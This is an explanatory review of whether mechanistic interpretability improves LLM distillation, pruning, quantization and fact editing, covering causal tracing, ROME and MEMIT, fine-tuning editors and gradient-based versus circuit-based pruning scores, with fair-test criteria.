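# Interpretability in model compression, distillation and editing: what it diagnoses and what it improves

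## The question and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works internally: which components act on a given input, what each one contributes, and how the contributions combine to produce an output. Most of this work concerns large language models, which cost a lot to run and are hard to correct after training. Engineers therefore compress them into smaller or cheaper models that behave much the same, and edit them to change single facts without retraining the whole model. They can do a good deal of this with gradients, weight sizes and trial runs, without knowing what any component is for. The question is whether an explanation of how a model works helps them compress and edit it better.

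### What engineers do to a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of applied interpretability, describes how each layer adds to every vector twice. First, attention heads working in parallel move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight a token should give to other tokens, then adds the weighted mixture to that token's vector. Second, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of units called neurons, processes each token separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers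 only add to the vectors, a researcher can remove the contribution of one head or one MLP and leave the others in place.

In distillation a small model, the student, learns to imitate a large one, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues in 2006 and its present form to Hinton and colleagues in 2015. A student can learn from the teacher's top answers alone. In logit distillation it matches the teacher's full output probabilities, which also show how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, write the loss as

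loss = (1/L) × Σₖ KL(teacher's probabilities at position k ‖ student's probabilities at position k)

where k runs over the L token positions of the text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary, with p the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. A temperature setting flattens both distributions beforehand, so that the less likely answers count for more. Feature-based distillation adds another target: the student must also reproduce some of the teacher's activations, the values that its components compute on the way to the output. An explanation could enter here, by picking out the activations worth copying.

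Pruning removes weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers from a trained model. Removing whole heads or layers speeds the model up on ordinary hardware but tends to reduce accuracy more than removing scattered single weights. Engineers usually choose what to remove using simple statistics. For example, Ghita and colleagues score a layer by one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors that enter it and the vectors that leave it, and they cut the lowest-scoring layers first because these change their input least. This score does not depend on what the layer does. After pruning, engineers commonly distil the original model into the pruned one to recover some of the lost accuracy.

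Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them, and sometimes the activations too, with fewer bits. It typically replaces 16 bits with 4 for weights alone, or with 8 for both. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods, and on two models the three quantization methods all kept more than 97% of the original score on knowledge tests. Pruning lowered scores more. After a common pruning method called Wanda removed half its weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests and 40% of its score on reasoning tests.

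Model editing changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer on a chosen fact, for example that the Colosseum is in Paris, ideally with no effect on anything else. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, calculate a small correction to the weight matrix of an MLP instead of training the model at length. To choose which layer to correct, the ROME paper used an early form of activation patching to look for where the model recalls the fact.

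### Circuits and their scores

A circuit is a small set of components hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. The oldest way to test such a hypothesis is ablation, which means setting a component's contribution to zero or to its average over many inputs and seeing what changes. Ablation is imprecise because an activation holds several kinds of information and ablation removes all of them.

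Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component gives a map of the behaviour, but only of what differs between the two prompts. Components that handle English grammar, or the fact that a place name should come next, do the same thing in both runs, so patching does not reveal them even if the output depends on them.

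Redundancy can also hide how important an attention head is. Some heads are backups that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was.

To judge a whole circuit, researchers leave it alone and disturb everything else. Patch faithfulness is how far the behaviour survives when every outside component takes its activation from another input. Ablation faithfulness is how far it survives when every outside component is simply gone, replaced by zero or by an average. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put both on one scale:

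F = (circuit − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Each term measures the same quantity, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. "Clean" is its value for the intact model on the original prompt, "corrupt" is its value for the intact model on the contrasting prompt, and "circuit" is its value when only the circuit works normally. Suppose the logit for Rome minus the logit for Paris is 3 on the Colosseum prompt and −3 on the Louvre prompt. If the difference is 2.4 with the components outside the circuit patched, the circuit's patch faithfulness is (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9. If the difference is only −1.5 with those components ablated, its ablation faithfulness is (−1.5 + 3) / 6 = 0.25. A difference of −3.6 under ablation would give a score of −0.1, meaning that the isolated circuit favours Paris more strongly than the intact model does on the Louvre prompt.

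Gaps of this size occur in practice. Seth and colleagues found a circuit in Google's Gemma-2-2B with a patch faithfulness of 1.00 and an ablation faithfulness of 0.24. They used a standard task in which the model must work out who receives the milk in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Negative scores also occur. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits that each contained 5% of the model, using the same kind of data they were found with. Four of the 59 circuits found with one popular search method did no better than a model with everything ablated.

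Researchers disagree about which kind of score to prefer. Heimersheim and Nanda usually recommend patching, partly because it keeps activations closer to values the model normally produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), however, reports that good scores were much easier to get with patching but the circuits were less complete than those from ablation with averages. For compression, the incomplete circuits are the greater concern, because a pruned model has to run without the missing parts on every input.

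### Diagnosis and engineering

An explanation of a network can be used for diagnosis or for engineering, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Diagnostic use means finding out, predicting or explaining something about the model. The *UniComp* scores, for example, show that a pruned model reasons badly; a diagnosis would identify which component's loss is responsible, and it would be a good diagnosis even if nobody could repair the damage. Engineering use means choosing an intervention based on the explanation, in the expectation that it will outperform methods that don't use one. Both uses may involve the same procedure. Zhang and colleagues point out that ablating a head to learn what it does and ablating it to change the model's behaviour are the same operation with different aims. A diagnosis succeeds if it is correct and gives engineers more information than an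 ordinary benchmark would, whereas an engineering method has to outperform the alternatives.

Researchers hope interpretability will improve compression and editing because someone who knows which components a model relies on could keep those, remove the rest, and make corrections in the right place. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that the field is partly driven by the intuition that understanding models should make them more efficient and reliable. They see particular promise in targeted repairs, because retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults.

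The contrary thought is that gradients already carry the information. Training computes, for every weight, how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. Multiplying this gradient by the weight itself gives an estimate of what deletion would do:

change in loss ≈ −weight × gradient

The estimate includes every route by which the weight affects the output, even routes that no researcher has described. On this view, a circuit is a partial summary of information the engineer has in full. The two camps' methods also overlap, because the fast methods for finding circuits use gradients too. Edge attribution patching, one of the fast methods in Seth and colleagues' toolkit, multiplies a gradient by the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. The comparison is therefore often between a gradient score for one narrow behaviour and a gradient score for the loss in general.

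However, the gradient estimate holds for small changes, and deleting a head is a large one. If two heads can replace each other, each looks dispensable alone, so a score that rates components one at a time may discard both. Knowing which heads can replace each other could in principle prevent this, but only experiments can show whether such knowledge is ever good enough to improve pruning.

Orgad and colleagues offer a definition that helps to sort those experiments. They propose calling interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action here is a decision people would not otherwise have taken. They grade such work on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" up to a full recipe, and on validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action achieves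 something. Early work that described MLPs as stores of keys and values scores low on both because it contained no specific recommendation, while the editing methods that grew out of it score high on both. The definition is broader than engineering use, as it also covers a doctor's decision to distrust a prediction. It is also more lenient, because an edit can be concrete and well validated without any proof that the explanation led to a better place for it than a method that takes less work.

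### Conditions of a fair test

Six conditions close that gap: equal budget, equal data, a strong plain baseline, a matched random control, several seeds, and a measure that is not itself an interpretability score. Orgad and colleagues include several of these among their criteria, and the others are routine in careful compression studies.

Equal budget means that the competing methods remove the same number of weights, use the same number of bits or train for the same time. Otherwise, a method can win by compressing the model less and so doing less damage. The comparison should also include the time needed to find the explanation. On GPT-2 Small, a very small model by today's standards, Seth and colleagues needed 66 seconds to find and score a circuit with edge attribution patching and 3,322 seconds with a search that tests connections one after another.

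Differences in data can also decide a comparison. Pruning methods use a small sample of text, the calibration data, to judge which weights matter, and von Rad and colleagues improved the reasoning of pruned models by up to 50% by choosing a sample suited to the task. If a circuit method has seen task examples and the baseline has seen only general text, the examples may account for the method's entire advantage. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) uses a cleaner design that fixes the student, teacher and amount of data and varies only the loss. Training the student only to copy the teacher's internal activations left it near 28% on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing gives 25%. Logit distillation reached 59.9%, and combining the two reached 60.6%. Conditions can be unequal even when the training recipe is fixed. *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation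 Across Student Designs* (2026), which used image models, warns that the same nominal weight on the activation-copying loss can affect different students very differently. In that study, one form of activation copying did worse than logit distillation alone in all 15 paired runs.

A plain baseline is a competing method that uses only weight sizes, activation statistics, loss gradients or ordinary training. Including one prevents what Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", in which interpretability methods are compared only with each other. The baseline must also be strong. Von Rad and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scored 77% on a test of school mathematics problems when intact, 19% after Wanda removed half its weights, and 37% after SparseGPT, another plain method, removed half. A circuit-based method that scored 30% would look like a clear advance if its developers compared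 it only with Wanda, but a clear failure if they compared it only with SparseGPT.

The matched random control applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same number or size. It rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that extent would have had the same effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests an intervention that sets 1,000 targeted weights to zero. For the control, the researchers sorted the weights of each matrix into ten bins by size and drew as many untargeted weights from each bin as the targeted set had there, so that the two sets differed only in which weights they contained. *Prune to Probe* (2026), a study of when a model can stop reasoning early, compares its circuit-guided pruning both with no pruning and with a random intervention that uses the same amount of compute. The Gemma circuit with perfect patch faithfulness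 did only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of the same size. The circuits in that experiment contained 70% of the model's components, and a random selection that large will include many of the components that matter.

Repeating an experiment with several seeds, meaning different random draws, rules out luck. Chance enters when researchers sample prompts to find a circuit and when they train a student. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that small changes in data or settings produce vastly different circuits, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that rephrasing the prompts also changes them. Seth and colleagues report steadier results. Across three samples, pairs of circuits shared 80% to 92% of the components that appeared in either. Some of that overlap is expected by chance, since two random selections of 70% of the components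 would share about 54% by the same measure. Seth and colleagues ran their pruning, quantization and fine-tuning experiments with only one seed.

The last condition is that a fair test must measure what a user of the model would notice, such as accuracy, speed, memory or the share of the original score that survives. A method that selects components for their faithfulness is almost certain to do well if it is then graded on faithfulness. Faithfulness scores are also unstable. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored a well-known circuit and got systematically lower values when they replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with activations from other prompts instead of averages. The test must also cover more than the target task. When Ghita and colleagues compressed a model for classifying financial headlines,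 its general knowledge collapsed well before its performance on the headlines did.

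## Editing facts: does finding where a fact is stored show where to change it?

Model editing offers an unusually direct test because ROME and MEMIT use an explanation of where a model recalls facts to select which weights to change. Researchers now call this approach locate-then-edit. The edits worked, and for a while this looked like evidence that the explanation was right and was the reason they worked.

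### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a high probability. The researcher saves every hidden state, meaning the vector that represents each token after each layer.
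2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the subject is noisy again, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

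The score for that hidden state is how much of the answer it brings back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map. The procedure is activation patching with a noisy prompt instead of a contrasting one.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.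 They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### From a map to an edit

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory. The matrix W receives a vector k, the key, which identifies the subject, and produces a vector v, the value, which carries what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. It gets the key k* by recording the input to W at the last token of "Space Needle" and averaging over 50 short random texts placed before the name. It finds the value v* by gradient descent, searching for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Then it changes the weights in one step:

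new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the change small for those keys. The update has rank one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to edit into a model. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer scored 87.9% and 40.4% on the same two measures. ROME generalised best when it edited middle layers, with a peak at layer 18,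 close to where tracing had found the strongest effects.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8, and MEMIT spreads each edit over all six. It first works out what the hidden state after layer 8 should be for every new fact. It then changes the MLP in layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap, the one in layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Within a layer, one least-squares calculation handles all the facts:

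Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the weights, K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R holds the gaps between the desired and current values, and C₀ stands for the keys the layer already uses. After 10,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT, 69.6% with plain fine-tuning, and 21.0% with ROME applied 10,000 times in a row. The MEMIT paper suggests that fine-tuning beat ROME because fine-tuning applied its objective only once. Few researchers followed up on this suggestion at the time, though it anticipated the argument of 2025.

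### Testing the link fact by fact

In the ROME paper, the tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also agree for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew and traced each one through the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They measured the effect of each restoration as the fraction of the lost probability it recovered. In their Space Needle example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.6 would have an effect of about 0.65. They also edited each fact separately at nine layers. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

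Strong tracing effects at a layer did not predict high rewrite scores there, as they should if the best place to edit a fact is the place that stores it. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%, even though tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the choice among those layers made little difference, and most of the variance probably reflects how poorly editing the last layer works. Scores this close to the maximum also leave tracing little to explain.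 Success on paraphrases is a better check in that respect, because the layer explained only 27.9% of its variance. Adding tracing raised that figure only slightly, to 30.3%.

To test whether tracing helps with other kinds of edit, Hase and colleagues tried five editing problems, each with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer and of five layers. The table uses their example, a prompt asking where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. The third column gives the range over the four methods, and the last gives the largest gain for any of them.

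| Problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer the model gave under noise | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
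| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even with noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Tracing helped most in Fact Forcing, a task that copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, with fine-tuning of five layers, adding the tracing results raised the explained variance only from 63.4% to 66.6%. An engineer would still have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

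The finding held when Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero. They also looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case the other facts were spread too thinly to locate. For ROME, tracing added 0.2 points for these facts. The experiments cover only short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

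### Why edits work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues tentatively suggest, but did not test, that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. Each layer adds to the same vector, so a large enough addition at an earlier or later layer may outweigh what the usual layer adds. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some of them happen to do so. This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle MLPs, but it extends to layers where tracing finds little. Hase and colleagues call the idea surprising because swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

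They also defend causal tracing on the grounds that it answers a different question. Tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas editing requires knowing which weights to change so that the model will say something else. Knowing the first need not help with the second. For the same reason, a successful edit at some location is poor evidence that the model stores the fact there, although such edits are commonly used to confirm explanations.

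Tracing helped ROME by drawing attention to the last token of the subject. ROME works better on average when it edits the representation of that token than when it edits another. Hase and colleagues accept this, though they note that nobody had checked it fact by fact. Their results do rule out a benefit from tracing each fact to choose its layer. Many researchers no longer trace at all. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit and noted that this made causal tracing unnecessary.

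### The return of fine-tuning

Hase and colleagues had questioned how to choose the layer to edit, but ROME and its successors still appeared to edit better than ordinary training. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning had done worse because researchers implemented it badly. Edits arrive one after another in many applications, so earlier studies trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved to the next and never returned. With this approach, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training, later facts overwrite earlier ones, and updates based on a single example are erratic enough to damage the model's other abilities.

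Ordinary training is breadth-first. It passes through the whole set of facts several times and averages the gradient over a small batch at each step. To test the effect of order separately from that of batch size, Yang and colleagues first switched to breadth-first order and kept the batch size at one. With a standard fine-tuning editor called FT-M on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, success on zsRE rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. They also divided 1,000 facts into five groups to measure forgetting. After depth-first training on all five groups, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. After breadth-first training, it gave the new answer for at least 97% of every group. Larger batches then reduced the damage to general abilities.

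The old baselines were also handicapped because they tuned the layers that locate-then-edit methods had chosen. Yang and colleagues searched for better layers by trial. In Llama-3-8B, they fine-tuned 160 locations separately, five in each of the 32 layers. Tuning almost any location gave near-perfect success on the edited facts. Tuning early layers, roughly 3 to 8, worked best for paraphrases, while tuning later layers best preserved general abilities. Yang and colleagues gave priority to general abilities and chose one MLP matrix in layer 22 for Llama. They chose the same kind of matrix in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B. They named the method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline.

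The search finds a place where training does what the engineer wants, without showing where the model stores anything. It chooses one place per model, whatever the fact, unlike fine-tuning that takes its components from a circuit. The results partly agree with the older account, since MLP matrices were the most reliable to tune and the early layers, which tracing had identified, were the best for paraphrases. An engineer could have learnt both from the trials alone. The exact place also seems to matter little. For larger Qwen models, up to 72 billion weights, Yang and colleagues skipped the search and used either layer 6 again or the layer at the same relative depth. Both rules kept success above 98% on 1,000 edits.

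LocFT-BF had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, with 3,000 edits in each, and beat the runner-up by an average of 33.7 points. On Llama-3-8B with zsRE facts, its success rate was 99.0%, compared with 64.5% for AlphaEdit and 26.2% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit is a successor of MEMIT that confines each change to directions meant to leave existing knowledge alone. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per edit, and MEMIT took 9.9. LocFT-BF was weaker on CounterFact's reworded prompts, which put irrelevant text before the question. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 11.8% on these prompts, while MEMIT scored 40.9%. MEMIT trains with random text in front of each prompt, and when Yang and colleagues added the same kind of text to LocFT-BF's training data, it overtook both MEMIT and AlphaEdit on these prompts. The largest test put 100,000 zsRE facts into the 72-billion-weight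 Qwen model. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on the original prompts and 57.6% on paraphrases, while its average on general benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

These comparisons do not meet all the conditions of a fair test. Yang and colleagues searched over locations for LocFT-BF in each of the three main models, but kept the competing methods' published settings apart from batch size. They also trained LocFT-BF repeatedly on all the edits together, while the other methods took them in sequence. They reply that an engineer who receives edits over time can add each new one to the collection and train again, since training takes little compute.

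Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier for a harder task, in which the new knowledge is a passage of text instead of a single fact. They varied the part of the answer that the training loss covers, the number of layers tuned, the component tuned, and whether the prompt follows the chat format the model was trained on. The loss mattered most. Some earlier baselines had computed it only at the final prediction token, and extending it to the whole answer more than doubled the overall score in the best configuration. Their recipe, FT-UKE, beat AnyEdit, the strongest specialised method, by 6.8 points on average when editing Llama-3-8B one passage at a time. With larger batches, another specialised method, UnKE, overtook AnyEdit, and FT-UKE's lead over the best specialised methods grew to 10.8 points. Tuning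 two attention matrices in one layer scored 84.5 for similarity of meaning, almost as high as the 85.1 from tuning the MLP matrix that the locate-then-edit account favours.

FT-UKE preserved unrelated answers less well than AnyEdit in some tests. With Llama on one of the two datasets, the similarity between these answers before and after editing was 81.1 for FT-UKE and 86.2 for AnyEdit.

### What later tests found

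Yang and colleagues measured damage with general benchmarks in place of the traditional locality score, which is the share of answers to unrelated prompts that an edit leaves unchanged. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, restored that measure, with severe results for fine-tuning. This is what they found after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Method | Edits that succeed | Paraphrases | Locality | General benchmarks |
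|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

LocFT-BF changed nearly every unrelated answer. It also lowered scores on general benchmarks by about 20 points, although Yang and colleagues had reported almost no loss with the same model and dataset. On zsRE it did much better, leaving 51% of unrelated answers unchanged and causing no loss on the benchmarks.

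Jeong and colleagues blame the usual training loss. It keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer long after that answer has become the most likely one, and it does not restrict changes to the probabilities of other tokens. Their method, KLOD, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 0.85 and penalises changes in how the model ranks the alternatives. KLOD trains the same matrix in layer 22 as LocFT-BF, so the gain in locality does not come from a better location. However, KLOD scores lower on paraphrases, and a locality of 45% means that most unrelated answers still changed.

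Locate-then-edit methods have also improved. The older ones break down as edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT one fact at a time and found that both made the model forget earlier edits and increasingly disturbed other facts, though MEMIT did so more slowly. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the breakdown to the way these methods add each correction on top of the last. It proves that the upper bound on the size of the edited weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if each correction ignores the earlier ones, and logarithmically if it only tries to protect them. Its alternative keeps a running summary of all the keys and adjusts the weights to match the solution for all the edits at once, which keeps the bound constant. The match is exact when the method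 edits a single layer, or several layers independently.

With this change, a version of MEMIT made 10,000 successive zsRE edits to Qwen3-8B, and the edited model still gave the new answer 90.9% of the time. It scored 70.5% on MMLU, three points lower than after 1,000 edits. On CounterFact, success was 91.3% but locality was only 8.8%. Liu and colleagues mainly compare their method with other locate-then-edit methods, so their results do not show whether it can match LocFT-BF or KLOD. The results suggest that part of fine-tuning's lead in 2025 came from handling all the edits jointly, which locate-then-edit methods can also do.

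Only some recent papers have adopted the newer view that fine-tuning is a strong editing method. *AnyEdit++* (2026) treats FT-UKE as a strong method and builds on it, whereas *DynEdit* (2026) still includes FT-L among its baselines. Yang and colleagues used the name FT-L for an editor that scored close to zero with either order of training. Locate-then-edit remains one of the main approaches, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) attributes this to its simplicity and strong results. Recent advances in locate-then-edit concern how to make an edit more than where to make it. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) refines the target values that the edited layer should produce, and Liu and colleagues took their choice of layers from earlier work.

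## Pruning: circuit scores compared with weight and gradient scores

To prune a model, an engineer scores every weight, head or neuron and removes those with the lowest scores. Circuit searches also score components, so their scores can be compared directly with those from simpler methods by removing the same share of the model under each and testing what still works. Some of the simpler scores, however, are closely related to the circuit scores.

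### Four scores

The oldest score is the size of a weight:

magnitude = |w|

Wanda also considers what the weight multiplies:

Wanda = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input to the weight across the calibration data. A large weight on an input that is nearly always zero contributes little, so Wanda marks it as removable. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Wanda compares a weight only with the other weights that feed the same output neuron. It does not compare the importance of weights in different layers, such as layer 3 and layer 20.

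The Taylor score adds up weight times gradient over a group of weights that must go together, such as those of one head:

Taylor = |Σ w × ∂L/∂w|

L is the loss on the calibration data. LLM-Pruner, a widely used tool for removing whole heads and neurons, offers this score.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), a circuit search, scores the connection from a component u to a later component v:

EAP = (x − x′) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

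The vector x is the output of u on the original prompt, and x′ is its output on a contrasting prompt. M is usually the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. Later components take as input the sum of the earlier components' outputs, so adding the scores of u's outgoing connections gives a score for u itself, (x − x′) · ∂M/∂x.

### Where gradient scores and circuit scores overlap

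Taylor and attribution patching use the same approximation. If a smooth function f takes a small step d away from a point z, it changes by about

f(z + d) − f(z) ≈ d · ∂f/∂z

For the Taylor score, z is the weights w and the step is −w, which sets them to zero. For attribution patching, z is an activation x and the step is x′ − x, which replaces it with its value from the other prompt. Both scores are first-order estimates, so they treat the gradient as constant along the step.

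In one case they even give the same number. Suppose a head computes an internal vector h and multiplies it by its output matrix W, so that it adds x = Wh to a token's vector. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is hⱼ × ∂L/∂xᵢ. Adding up weight times gradient over the whole matrix gives

Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ × hⱼ × ∂L/∂xᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂L/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the attribution score with x′ set to zero. Apart from the sign, which the Taylor score drops, the two scores differ only in the replacement (zero or the activation from another prompt) and the quantity measured (a general loss or performance on one task). An engineer can make either choice without a theory of what the head does, so "circuit-guided" and "gradient-based" describe overlapping sets of methods.

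The newer circuit scores vary this recipe or depart from it. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two activations, which helps when the gradient changes along the way. EAP-GP follows a curved path that adapts to the model. CD-T uses no gradients and instead splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, then tracks both parts forward through the layers. IBCircuit trains a soft mask over the components with the loss

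α × task loss + β × penalty

where the penalty pushes the mask towards keeping few components. This resembles a pruning method that Kinas and colleagues describe, Sheared LLaMA, which also learns a mask by minimising a loss plus a penalty on the number of components it keeps. IBCircuit comes from interpretability research and Sheared LLaMA from compression research, but an engineer could use either to prune.

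### A small example

In this example, each of three components multiplies its input by its only weight, w, and adds the product to the model's output. For simplicity, both gradient scores use the same quantity, the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and g is the gradient of that lead with respect to the product.

| Component | w | Input, original prompt | Input, contrasting prompt | g | Magnitude | Wanda | Taylor | EAP |
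|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The Taylor score for C, for example, is 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, and its EAP score is (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × (−2)) × 0.8 = 1.6. The four scores produce four different rankings. An engineer who had to remove one component would choose C using magnitude or Wanda, A using Taylor, and B using EAP.

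If the lead depends linearly on the three products, the Taylor score is exactly how much the lead drops when a component is deleted, and deleting B causes the largest drop. EAP gives B a score of zero because B does the same thing on both prompts, like the grammar components that activation patching does not reveal. An explanation of how the model tells the two prompts apart is right to omit B, but B is a bad component to delete.

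### The CircuitKIT comparison

CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of these scores. Its studies of pruning, quantization and selective fine-tuning all use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the BoolQ test, with 128 examples for finding each circuit and separate examples for testing. In the pruning study, Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks by setting them to zero, and varied only the score used to choose them. Circuit scores made less difference in quantization and selective fine-tuning.

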